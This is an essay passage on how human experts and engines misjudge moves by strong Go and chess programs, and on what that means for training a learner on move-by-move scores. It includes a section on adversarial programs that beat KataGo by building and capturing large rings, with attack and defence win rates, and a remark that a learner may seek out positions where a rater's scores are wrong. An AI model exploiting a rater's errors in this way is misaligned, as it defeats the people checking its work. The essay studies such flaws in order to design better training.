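The pawn move 30.d5 opens a diagonal from White's bishop on b2 towards the knight on f6 and the rook behind it. AlphaZero's policy network ranked it only fourth, and the move it ranked first turned out to be one of the worst candidates. In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues show the search up to a million simulations, during which AlphaZero considered 30.c6 and eventually chose 30.d5. So AlphaZero would have misjudged this move too if it had relied on its policy network without searching, even though that network had learned from millions of games.

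The user blog post *AlphaZero vs the Drawn Evaluation* gives a Stockfish evaluation from a game of this kind, in which AlphaZero gave up several pawns. At move 38 Stockfish scored the position at +0.2, a fifth of a pawn and practically level, but five moves later the position was lost. This is only one evaluation, and an engine run at home may not give the same score as it did during the match. Still, it fits what Sadler and Regan call the prevalence of 0.00 evaluations in engine analysis.

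Ken Regan's figures cover more moves. In a reply to a reader of his post, he said he ran the first ten games through two traditional engines and measured how far, on average, the moves fell short of the engine's own choice, in units of about a pawn.

| Engine that judged the games | Average error of AlphaZero's moves | Average error of Stockfish's moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Komodo 11.2 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
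| Stockfish 8 | 0.023 | 0.024 |

Neither engine scored AlphaZero's play as full of mistakes. AlphaZero won all ten games, yet Stockfish 8 rated the two sides' play almost equally good. Those scores can't all be accurate. A level position became a lost one in each game, so accurate scores would show the loser's errors adding up to several pawns more per game than the winner's. The gap was less than a tenth of a pawn per game by Stockfish's count and about 0.4 by Komodo's. The engines must have scored many of the losing moves as sound and then, a few moves later, scored the resulting positions lower than before.

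Regan thought ten games were too few to discuss in the post itself, and the errors he measured may not add up exactly as pawns do. Even so, a learner trained on Stockfish 8's scores for these games would have been rewarded nearly as much for losing moves as for winning ones.

The error came from a way of scoring positions that Stockfish's developers have since replaced. Sadler (2025), in *Whole-board play!*, recalls that the engine was still "Classical" in 2020, before it moved to NNUE, a type of small neural network.

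### Did grandmasters call the moves mistakes?

The preprint appeared on 5 December 2017 with ten wins by AlphaZero, and ChessBase's *Alpha Zero comparing orang utans and apples* (2017) reported professionals' reactions eight days later. All of these professionals could have known who had won. A player would have needed to see a position without the players' names or the result to judge it without hindsight, which was unlikely for anyone outside the project because of how DeepMind released the games.

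The recorded reactions are mostly admiring. Ken Regan, an International Master, called two of AlphaZero's bishop moves "ethereal". DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and go* reports that the chess community found the style ground-breaking and "unconventional", though DeepMind is not a neutral source on how its own work was received. Admiration after a win is also weak evidence that the same people would have approved of the move beforehand.

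A review on the site of the Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge comes closer to the popular story. In one game AlphaZero, with Black, moved a knight towards the white king and let Stockfish take two pawns (13...Ne7 14.Bxb7 Rb8 15.Bxa6). The reviewer finds it hard to believe that any human would consider this, because the loss of the pawns is so obvious, but says that after a few more moves most humans would suddenly prefer Black. If so, human raters would have marked the knight move down and changed their minds a few moves later. But this reviewer was guessing about other people and already knew how the game went.

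Sadler's surprise in "Endgame class" is better evidence, because he had nothing to gain by admitting it. But he doesn't say he would have scored the move below his own plan. He also knew many human games that resembled AlphaZero's. Alongside "Endgame class" he prints a 2007 win by Magnus Carlsen, and alongside "Risky rooks" a game from 2000 in which Judit Polgar used her queen to tie down the enemy king and rook. According to Keene, the book concludes that AlphaZero played in the style of Garry Kasparov. Players who had studied Carlsen, Polgar and Kasparov had often seen material given up for activity, so they had reason to rate such sacrifices higher than Stockfish 8 did.

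The misjudgment with the best evidence behind it is therefore the older engine's.

### Four grandmasters tested on AlphaZero's choices

A fairer test gives strong players positions whose answers they don't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with four top grandmasters in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Their 2025 revision describes all four as former or current world champions.

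Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters positions that illustrated concepts from AlphaZero's network especially well, not a random sample of chess positions. To find these concepts, they searched the network for patterns of activity that went with a consistent preference for one kind of continuation over another, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that were teachable, meaning that another network could learn from examples to choose AlphaZero's moves, and new, meaning that they belonged more to AlphaZero's games than to human ones.

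The four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of positions without help. They then studied positions with AlphaZero's answers, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first.

None of the grandmasters can therefore have had a perfect score at the start, and in some positions even players of that strength did not find AlphaZero's move. This is the closest the chess evidence comes to a blind misjudgment, but it falls short of one. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, so a grandmaster who chose a different move of equal value got no credit. Sadler's plan in "Endgame class" would have been marked wrong for the same reason. The grandmasters also had to find moves, which is a different task from rating them.

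Four players are too few to measure the improvement well. If the teaching had no effect and the two sets of positions were equally hard, each player would have had at most an even chance of doing better the second time, so the chance of all four improving would have been at most one in sixteen. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one. Practice could also have helped, and the study had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so nobody can separate the effect of practice from that of the teaching. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

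The researchers picked positions because they were unlike human play, so the scores don't measure how often grandmasters go wrong in ordinary positions. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that they could find some of what they had missed once they had seen examples. Those examples came from AlphaZero, so raters who prepared by studying them would be training the learner indirectly on game results, as an engine used as a rater would.

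## How often are experts wrong about a move when the answer can be checked?

In the cases so far, the right answer came from an engine, and engines make mistakes too. Chess endings with only a few pieces left are better for counting experts' errors, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position in them.

### Chess endings that computers have solved

An endgame database, or tablebase, covers every legal arrangement of a few given pieces. A program builds it backwards from checkmate. It first marks as lost every position in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats these two rules until nothing changes, and any positions still unmarked are draws. The finished database gives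 the result of each position with perfect play, which nobody can compute for the whole game, and the number of moves it takes. By 2005 tablebases covered all endings with up to six pieces, including the kings, and they now cover seven.

In 1983 Ken Thompson made a database of perfect play for the chess ending of two bishops against a knight. Chess theory had long held that the side with the knight could often draw, but the database showed that the bishops generally win. Some of these wins could still end in draws in tournaments, where a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. But the experts were wrong about many positions, and playing the ending could not easily have corrected them, because if nobody knew how to win with the bishops, the games would have ended in draws and seemed to confirm the theory.

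John Roycroft, a British authority on endings, then tried to master this one using the database, and called his account "Expert against the Oracle". The database gives the right move in any position but no reason for it, so a person who wants to play the ending has to work out a method from millions of correct moves.

Players can also be right about the result of a position without knowing how to reach it. Thompson had earlier made a database for queen against rook, and at a tournament in New Jersey he and others challenged top players to win with the queen. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* reports that the players called this "quite easy" and then failed repeatedly against the computer's best defence. They were right that the queen wins, but many of their moves probably kept the win without bringing it closer. A rater who only distinguished wins, draws and losses would have given all those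 moves +1, and a learner trained on such scores could keep moving in a won position forever without winning. In outcome-based training, a discount factor below 1 prevents this by making a quick win worth more than a slow one. A rater who scores moves one at a time has to include the same preference for speed in the scores.

The ending with two bishops against a knight is famous because the verdict on it changed so much. Endgame databases have seldom overturned the accepted verdict on a major standard position, although the complete seven-piece set did change several. Engines don't always do better than people in endings. Without a database, they still miss some of the wins with a rook against a bishop.

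### A Go opening that professionals used to avoid

No database exists for Go openings, but professionals have changed their minds about some of them. The clearest example is the early 3-3 invasion. Players often begin with a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. The opponent can invade underneath it, on the 3-3 point, and will usually get a small territory in the corner, while the first player gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to advise against invading early because they considered the wall worth more than the corner on a nearly empty board. After AlphaGo and later programs began to invade early, professionals did too.

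Their views had already begun to shift during the match with Lee Sedol. After the fourth game, the Korean 9-dan Song Taegon said that people were rethinking moves they had regarded as undesirable or bad, according to Google. Ten years later, the early invasion is routine. In July 2026, KataGo played it against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, in the second game of a match. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin steered the game into a long joseki, a standard sequence of corner moves, that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. Professionals call this sequence the "AlphaGo joseki".

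The old advice was a misjudgment if it ranked the early invasion below worse moves. The invasion's popularity alone doesn't prove this, because professionals copy the moves that engines rate highest, and an engine may rate a move only very slightly above the alternatives. Somebody has to grade the moves to measure how serious such errors are.

### Professional moves since 1950, graded by KataGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, it compared the winning chance after KataGo's own choice with that after the professional's move. If these are 52% and 49%, the professional's move scores 100 − (52 − 49) = 97.

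About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's. The other 60% are not all errors, because several moves in an opening position can be about equally good, as David Wu found for move 37. So by KataGo's standard, professionals chose a worse move in the opening at most about 60% of the time.

The average quality of the moves changed fairly little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. During those 66 years professionals could learn from their results and from one another's criticism, but by this measure neither improved their openings much. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first new move in each game, the one that produced a sequence with which no earlier game in their collection had begun. The table gives the average quality of these new moves and of all others, in percentage points of winning chance, compared with other moves before strong engines arrived.

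| | Before strong engines | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Professionals used to lose an extra 0.6 percentage points when they played a new move, and now they lose an extra 0.1. Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to try new moves and that this improved their decisions, though they say they have not established the causal chain.

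Shin and colleagues also tested whether players had simply memorised KataGo-like moves. The improvement remained when they excluded every move that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves played after the opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, and in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a new sequence, so they reasoned that nobody could have memorised the right answer.

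A competitive Go player disagrees in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. Chess players memorise whole-board positions, but Go players memorise joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in a corner, and the corners hardly affect each other early in the game. In an example from the writer's own practice, the whole-board position was new at move 7, according to a database of 80,000 games, but both players had memorised every move they made up to move 36 for that part of the board. The writer makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60. On this view, the tests for memorisation can't detect it, because a new board position can consist entirely of familiar corners. Leaving out moves that match the engine's first choice doesn't help either, since players often know its second and third choices as well.

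The post also notes that the same group's earlier paper, from 2021, found no improvement after move 60, which is when the writer thinks most games are decided. The writer concludes that professionals have copied the engines' opening patterns without getting better at the rest of the game.

The objection about memorisation is convincing, but the claim that the rest of the game has not improved is less so, because the measure has a flaw that the post itself explains. On the writer's computer, White's chance of winning from an empty board is 60% with 7.5 extra points and 44% with 6.5, so one point is worth about 16 percentage points at the start. Later, when one player is far ahead, a mistake of several points may hardly change the chances. If professionals now lose fewer points in such positions, a measure based on winning chances would mostly miss the improvement. Counting the points lost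 would be a better test, and KataGo can estimate the score.

The same figures show that the gain in the opening is small. An improvement of 0.6 percentage points on each of a player's 30 moves adds up to 18 percentage points. According to the post, a one-point mistake early in the game often lowers the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the gain is worth between one and two points per game. This estimate is rough because winning chances don't add up exactly. Whether the gain came from understanding or from memory makes little difference to a rater, as long as the learner's moves stay within the patterns the rater has memorised.

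### The best human player against KataGo

The July 2026 match gives an idea of how far the strongest human trails a strong engine over a whole game. Shin Jin-seo played Black in all three games and started with two stones on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts this handicap at roughly 18 points, and the broadcast estimated it at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning.

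| Game | Date | Result | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 July | Shin Jin-seo resigned | 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 4.5 points | 290 moves |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin Jin-seo won by 11.5 points | 221 moves |

If Shin Jin-seo started 18.5 points ahead, he lost 14 points of his lead over about 145 moves in game 2 and 7 points over about 110 moves in game 3. On average, he lost about a tenth of a point per move, or less, compared with KataGo. Some of this was probably deliberate, since a player who is ahead can give up a point for safety. But the losses can be spread unevenly across moves. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated chance of winning game 1 was above 99% until he made one serious error in the lower right corner. A rater with the same strengths and weaknesses would score most moves almost correctly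 but occasionally approve a disastrous one.

Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap. Some analysts had suggested before the match that even six stones might be necessary, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and the result makes that look much too high. However, Shin Jin-seo had never beaten an engine of similar strength with two stones in practice, and after the match he said he still couldn't be confident of doing so consistently. The conditions also helped him. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), could not calculate during his turns. The true gap under these conditions is probably two stones or a little more, which is about as large as the gap between the top and the bottom of the professional ranks. With more time per move, KataGo would presumably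 be further ahead.

The 9-dan commentator Park Jung-sang believes that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years learning from engines. If he is right, players have improved by much more than the one or two points they gained in the opening, and most of the improvement came after move 60. That contradicts the blog post, but Park was giving an impression on the day of a victory, without measurements.

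### Mistakes that people saw and AlphaGo did not

Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo. AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of the game, then Lee played move 78, which Michael Redmond called "really brilliant". According to Google, commentators identified AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as a mistake. If Redmond's later view of move 78 is right, AlphaGo had a sufficient answer and didn't find it. Google published its summary after the game, so hindsight may have helped the commentators, although they did blame a particular move rather than the whole game.

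If AlphaGo had trained on this game, the loss would have counted equally against every move it made, whereas a rater who saw what was wrong with move 79 could have marked down only that move.

In the fifth game, Redmond thought that AlphaGo made a similar mistake at move 48. AlphaGo played well afterwards and won a close game after 280 moves. Redmond knew that AlphaGo had won when he criticised the move, so the result can't have prompted his criticism. Google was more cautious and wrote that the move looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". This was five days after move 37, so people had a reason to give AlphaGo the benefit of the doubt. If Redmond was right, crediting the move because AlphaGo won would have rewarded a mistake, and his rating would have been more accurate than the result.

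Neither of these moves shows that people can regularly find errors in a program much stronger than they are. Attacks on KataGo are better evidence.

### How amateurs can see a blunder that KataGo misses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

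The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search runs per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With ten million runs per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

During most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues write that a human would avoid these mistakes. Amateurs beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

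KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-made positions with such rings. Later networks hardly ever lost to the original attacking program. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against one of these networks, and it won 47% of their games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacking program took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table shows how often a newly trained attacking program won when the defender used 65,536 search runs per move.

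| Defence | Attacking program's wins |
| --- | --- |
| Training from hand-made positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attacks again used rings, but with different ring sizes and different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences hardly matter to a person defending against them. The defences did help. Training against a known attack worked well and took little computing power, and new attacks took more computing power to find. But KataGo seems to have learned each version separately, whereas a beginner can learn to avoid the whole class after a short explanation.

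Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself may never have to defend a ring-shaped group against an opponent who knows how to attack it, and it can learn only from positions that come up in its games. A human rater would have marked KataGo down for playing elsewhere while its ring was in danger, and in this kind of position the rater would almost always have been right.

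These attacks also cast doubt on using KataGo to judge human play. The doubt is small for the opening moves that Shin, Kim and colleagues graded, because the rings take many moves to build and the attacking program has to steer the game toward them. It is more serious for a learner that trains on KataGo's scores, because the learner may find positions where the scores are wrong.

### When a champion gave a computer too much credit

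People can also make the opposite error and assume a computer's move is deeper than it is. The usual example is Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

Blay, in *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from the time of AlphaGo's match, describes the second game of Kasparov's match against Deep Blue. Kasparov offered a pawn as bait, because chess computers of the time tended to take whatever they could. At move 36 Deep Blue ignored the pawn and made a quiet positional move that a good human player might have chosen. Kasparov recognised how good the move was, but found it so unlike a computer's that he accused IBM of secretly using human help.

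Kasparov, then the world champion, later resigned the game. The next day he learned that Deep Blue had made a mistake near the end, and that he might have been able to force a draw by repeatedly checking its king. If so, he had accepted a faulty move as sound and resigned a position he could have drawn.

People disagree about whether the position in which Kasparov resigned was a draw. Blay reports that, according to modern computer analysis, it was a win for Deep Blue. If so, Kasparov was right that he would lose against perfect play, and his resignation was not a blunder. But Deep Blue in 1997 might not have found the way to escape the checks, so he may still have had a practical chance of a draw.

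In another popular story, about the first game, a bug caused Deep Blue to make a pointless rook move, and Kasparov took the move for very deep calculation. This would be the better example of reading depth into a weak move, but it relies on what people involved in the match recalled years later, and nobody can know how much the move affected Kasparov in the next game.

Similar trust in engines still affects players. Yangcheng Evening News comments that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group alone, a human opponent is almost sure that it has a reply ready, and this influences the human's choices. In game 2 of his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo could have played safely but instead cut its large central group in two, a move that Korea JoongAng Daily credits with securing his advantage. In training, a rater who always trusted the engine would give its errors high scores because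 it was usually right.

### Why people remember the wrong alarms

Among people who follow the subject, move 37 is far better known than move 48 in the fifth game. Stories about doubted moves that won are more interesting than stories about doubted moves that were bad, so people repeat them more often. Neither these stories nor a collection of cases where experts were right to doubt a move can show how often experts are wrong. Measuring that requires knowing how many moves the experts judged in total and how many they misjudged.

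Suppose an expert watches 1,000 moves by a very strong program, 10 of which are errors. The expert flags 8 of the 10 errors and 42 of the 990 sound moves, so only 8 of the 50 flags, or 16%, are right. Now suppose the same expert watches a weaker program that makes 100 errors in 1,000 moves, and that the expert's ability to tell errors from sound moves hasn't changed.

| | Very strong program | Weaker program |
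| --- | --- | --- |
| Real errors in 1,000 moves | 10 | 100 |
| Errors that the expert flags | 8 | 80 |
| Sound moves that the expert flags | 42 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 68% |
| Errors among the moves not flagged | 2 of 950 | 20 of 882 |

In general, if the program makes errors at a rate *e*, and the expert flags a share *h* of the errors and a share *f* of the sound moves, then

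share of flags that are right = h·e / (h·e + f·(1 − e))  (6)

In both columns, *h* is 80% and *f* is about 4.2%, and only *e* changes. When a program gets better, the experts who criticise it look worse, even if their judgment hasn't changed. Professionals in 2016 had reason to expect errors from Go programs, because earlier programs had made many.

With the strong program, 84% of the expert's alarms are wrong, but the expert judges 956 of the 1,000 moves correctly. A newspaper would report only the alarms, and it would probably judge them by who won. Suppose the program wins every game in which the expert flagged a sound move and half of the games in which the expert flagged a real error. Then 46 of the 50 flagged moves come from games the program won. Someone who treats each win as proof that the expert was wrong will count four correct alarms as mistakes. Move 48 could easily be miscounted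 in this way.

Flags can also be useful for training when only a small share of them are correct. Suppose a learner replaces all 50 flagged moves with sound ones. It avoids 8 real errors and gives up 42 moves that were fine. This is worthwhile if the average error does more than 42/8, or about five, times as much harm as replacing one sound move with another. AlphaGo's error at move 79 may have lost it the game, and the captured rings lost KataGo its games, whereas several moves were about as good as move 37. In such cases, the errors do far more than five times as much harm as the unnecessary replacements.

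But people picked those cases because they were striking, and the 80% and 4.2% figures are invented. To measure the real rates, professionals would have to score a random sample of a strong engine's moves mixed with known errors, without being told which were which or who won the games.

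## Why do experts misjudge a move that is on the board in front of them?

An expert may give a good move a low score because of an error of foresight. A familiar pattern may have hidden the move's merits, or its consequences may lie further ahead than anyone can calculate. But the expert may also be predicting something different from what the program predicts, such as the margin in points when only winning matters, or the result if a different player finishes the game. The expert's forecast can then be accurate and still disagree with the program's.

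### Familiar patterns hide better ideas

Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured it in chess players in *Inflexibility of Experts*. Their first problem had two solutions. One was smothered mate, a five-move win with a queen sacrifice that every trained player knows. The other was less familiar and took three moves. Players thought aloud while looking for the shortest win, with no time limit. Anyone who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only the shorter win worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

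| Players | Average rating | Found the shorter win when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | – |
| 6 International Masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| 11 Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 Class A players | 1895 | – | 63% |
| 8 Class B players | 1677 | – | 13% |
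| 8 Class C players | 1506 | – | 0% |

All the stronger players saw smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution, typically for seven to ten seconds. Those who failed to find one had looked for about as long as those who succeeded. With smothered mate on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. The two groups are about 600 rating points apart, and by the usual rating formula a Class B player would score about 3% against a Master.

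Nobody lost anything by choosing smothered mate, since both lines force a win. In the second experiment, which is closer to ordinary play, players had five minutes to find the best move, and the familiar move was worse. In four difficult positions, a group of grandmasters and International Masters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. In one of these positions the familiar move lost by force, and even there a quarter of the strongest group missed the best move.

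Eye movements show how the effect works. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that candidate masters who said they were looking for a shorter win kept looking at the squares that mattered for smothered mate. The effect also continued when smothered mate was no longer possible. Players who had already seen the version with smothered mate took 78 seconds to solve the version without it, compared with 37 seconds for a comparable group who had not seen the earlier version.

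Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it, but no expert chose it when it was a blunder. This seems to conflict with the result from the position where the familiar move lost by force, but perhaps the blunder was easier to see in Sheridan and Reingold's positions.

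These players had to find a move, whereas a rater already has it on the board, which should help a good deal. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions of the first problem to twelve other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. It looked obvious once it had been pointed out, and the experts guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it. The true figures were 18% and 0%.

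The third experiment is the most worrying for raters, because most of the players mentioned the right move but dismissed it. Twelve specialists in a particular opening saw three positions in turn. In the first, Black's best plan was to advance a pawn. In the second, a white bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed. In the third, the bishop was still there, but a white knight had moved too far away to help, so the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the seven other players did. The strongest players were dissatisfied with the alternatives too, so they went back and examined the pawn advance more closely.

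Fan Hui's first reaction to move 37, for which he could give no reason, fits this pattern. Raters should make this kind of error less often if they are stronger players or have to find a concrete refutation before marking a move down.

### The consequences lie too far ahead

Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety and follows computer Go, describes another way experts misjudge a move, in an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA. The program plays an opening move that looks bad because the expert sees a reply that seems to refute it. The program answers that reply with something the expert had not considered. After this happens two more times, the expert realises that the reply was not so good and the opening move was better than it looked. Filan thinks that looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200, is often enough to correct the mistake. For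 errors like these, a rater could play the position forward before scoring it.

Filan doubts that move 37 belongs in this group, because the commentators seemed to make sense of it soon after they saw it. He guesses, without reporting a test, that a 5-dan amateur would have scored the move low but that a top professional in March 2016 might have scored it high. Lindner, who also reports no test, expects a lower score from a human expert but suggests that a team of experts debating the move might have come to accept it. He also argues that people are much better at judging moves than at inventing them.

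David Wu says that any strong player can see the shapes that the likely continuations of move 37 lead to, and that the hard part is judging whether those shapes will be good to have over the next 50 to 100 moves. He expects that neither people nor engines can work this out by calculation alone.

Rough arithmetic supports him. If each side has only three plausible moves at every turn, there are about 59,000 possible lines after ten moves, which an engine can search in full. After 50 moves there are about 7 × 10²³. Ten million search runs would cover every line to a depth of only 14 moves. A real search goes deeper by skipping most lines, but it still relies on its network's evaluation of the positions where it stops.

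A professional in 2016 could have disliked the shoulder hit without missing a variation, because his feel for such positions came from games between people, who had avoided this kind of exchange and so had seldom seen how it turned out. Wu thinks that professionals today may feel differently about it, mostly from practising with engines and getting feedback from them rather than from any explanation. He doubts that a useful explanation in words is possible. If he is right, no amount of extra thinking time would have corrected a rater's judgment of move 37, although a rater with better intuition might have judged it correctly. Wu sees the engines' advantage as one of degree, like a top professional's ability to find moves by feel that most strong amateurs wouldn't consider.

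*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reviews some of the evidence from chess on how much thinking longer generally helps. In a study by Burns, players' ranks in five-minute games accounted for 64–81% of the variance in their ranks by ratings from slow games. Burns concluded that strong and weak players differ mainly in fast, intuitive judgment. But these figures only compare players with one another, and the ranking could stay the same even if everyone played much worse in fast games.

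Another study in that review, by Calderwood and colleagues, compared three chess masters with three Class B players in fast and slow games. A chess expert graded the moves, and the masters' grades were as high in fast games as in slow ones. But the grades for the slow games did not distinguish the masters from the Class B players, even though the masters' ratings implied they would win nearly every game against them. This may be because a few serious errors can decide a game but hardly change an average grade, and the study had only six players. Training an AI on those grades would have done little to make it play like a master instead of a Class B player.

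### Points and the chance of winning

AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, whereas strong human players tend to value moves in points, as *Derived metrics for the game of Go (2020)* notes. The two measures usually agree, but they often rank moves differently when one side is ahead.

Irpan (2016) quotes an example from a Go forum in which one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and another wins by 10 points 80% of the time. The table adds an invented 5-point margin for lost games.

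| | Safe move | Ambitious move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 90% | 80% |
| Margin in the games won | +1 | +10 |
| Margin in the games lost | −5 | −5 |
| Average margin | +0.4 | +7 |
| Average result (win = +1, loss = −1) | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The safe move gives up 6.6 points, but the ambitious move loses an extra game in every ten, so someone who counts points will judge the two moves differently from someone who counts wins. Irpan adds that AlphaGo did not weigh points against wins, because its training gave it no information about the margin of victory.

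Some apparent endgame mistakes are therefore sound ways of removing risk, which Irpan calls consolidation. Younggil An, an 8-dan professional, called AlphaGo's move 80 in the first game against Lee Sedol "slack". In *Four More Games*, written after that game, Kierulf wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing Lee's remaining chances in that area. Other moves give up points and gain nothing. If a program is almost certain to win whatever it plays, it has no reason to choose the move that keeps the most points. These moves are not errors either, as long as the win really is safe.

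*SAI (2019)* measured how people judge such play. The paper compared SAI, a Go program that can aim for a high score, with Leela Zero, an open-source program that maximises its chance of winning. Two strong amateurs, a 4-dan and a 3-dan, examined 40 games on a small 9 by 9 board and said whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

| Winner | Average winning margin | Games with no suboptimal move by the winner |
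| --- | --- | --- |
| Leela Zero | 6.3 points | 55% |
| SAI, aiming for a high score | 16.0 points | 90% |

Leela Zero won more games than SAI, but the amateurs criticised its winning play far more often. An AI trained to avoid the moves they criticised might have won by more points without winning more often.

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go (2018)* warned that if a program is rewarded directly for its margin of victory, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a very good chance of winning by half a point. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games (2022)* tested this by training a version of Leela Zero on the score difference alone. The program learned to play, but it stopped improving early and ended up weaker than a comparable program trained on wins.

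KataGo uses a compromise. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go (2019)* explains, its search adds a bonus for the score to the value of winning:

u(x) = c · f((x − x₀) / b)  (7)

Here *x* is the final margin, *x₀* is the margin at the centre of the bonus, *b* is the width of the board, and *f* is a curve that rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. The constant *c* was 0.5 at the start of the main training run and 0.4 after two days. An extra point near *x₀* therefore increases the bonus, but very large wins add little. The bonus was meant partly to make KataGo more useful to people analysing their own games. The remedy is simpler for human raters, who can be asked for the chance of winning instead of the number of points.

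This explanation doesn't justify every strange move by AlphaGo. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, points to moves 87 and 161 of the fourth game, threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later chances. AlphaGo was behind by then, and a program that treats a narrow loss the same as a heavy one readily gives up points when its estimated chance of winning is low. But throwing away later chances also makes a comeback less likely, so critics of those two moves were right whether they judged them by points or by the chance of winning.

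### Who plays on from here?

Suppose a sacrifice wins if the player finds five difficult moves in a row and loses otherwise, while a quiet alternative gives an expected score of 60%. A player with a 95% chance of finding each difficult move will win 77% of games with the sacrifice (0.95⁵), but a player with an 80% chance will win only 33%. The sacrifice is better only for a player who finds each move more than about 90% of the time. An expert who rates it lower may therefore have judged his own chances correctly but underestimated the program's.

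*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this with chess engines. In its tag-team games, each side has a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which one plays it. The partners are not allowed to consult each other. The weak partner was Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of players rated about 1100 on an online chess site, who are weaker than roughly 80% of the site's players. The usual strong partner was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, rated about 3050. Hamade and colleagues then built three replacements for Leela.

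| Replacement | How it allows for weak players | Score with Maia, against Leela with Maia | Score alone, against Leela alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | Searches with Maia's own moves and evaluations | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | Averages over who might play the next two moves | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | Leela, trained further on tag-team games | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three were much weaker than Leela when playing alone but better than Leela when paired with a weak partner. Being weaker did not help by itself, because a second copy of Maia in the strong engine's place scored only 7.5%.

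By Leela's evaluation, Expector's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance and Leela's own moves lost 1.16, so a rater using that evaluation would have preferred Leela's moves. But Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, so Expector's team won more often. Leela's evaluation was accurate if a strong engine played on for both sides, but in these games Maia played half the time.

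Part of Expector's advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its partner scored 57%. The value of a move therefore depends on how strong both sides are, as with the queen sacrifice in Légal's mate.

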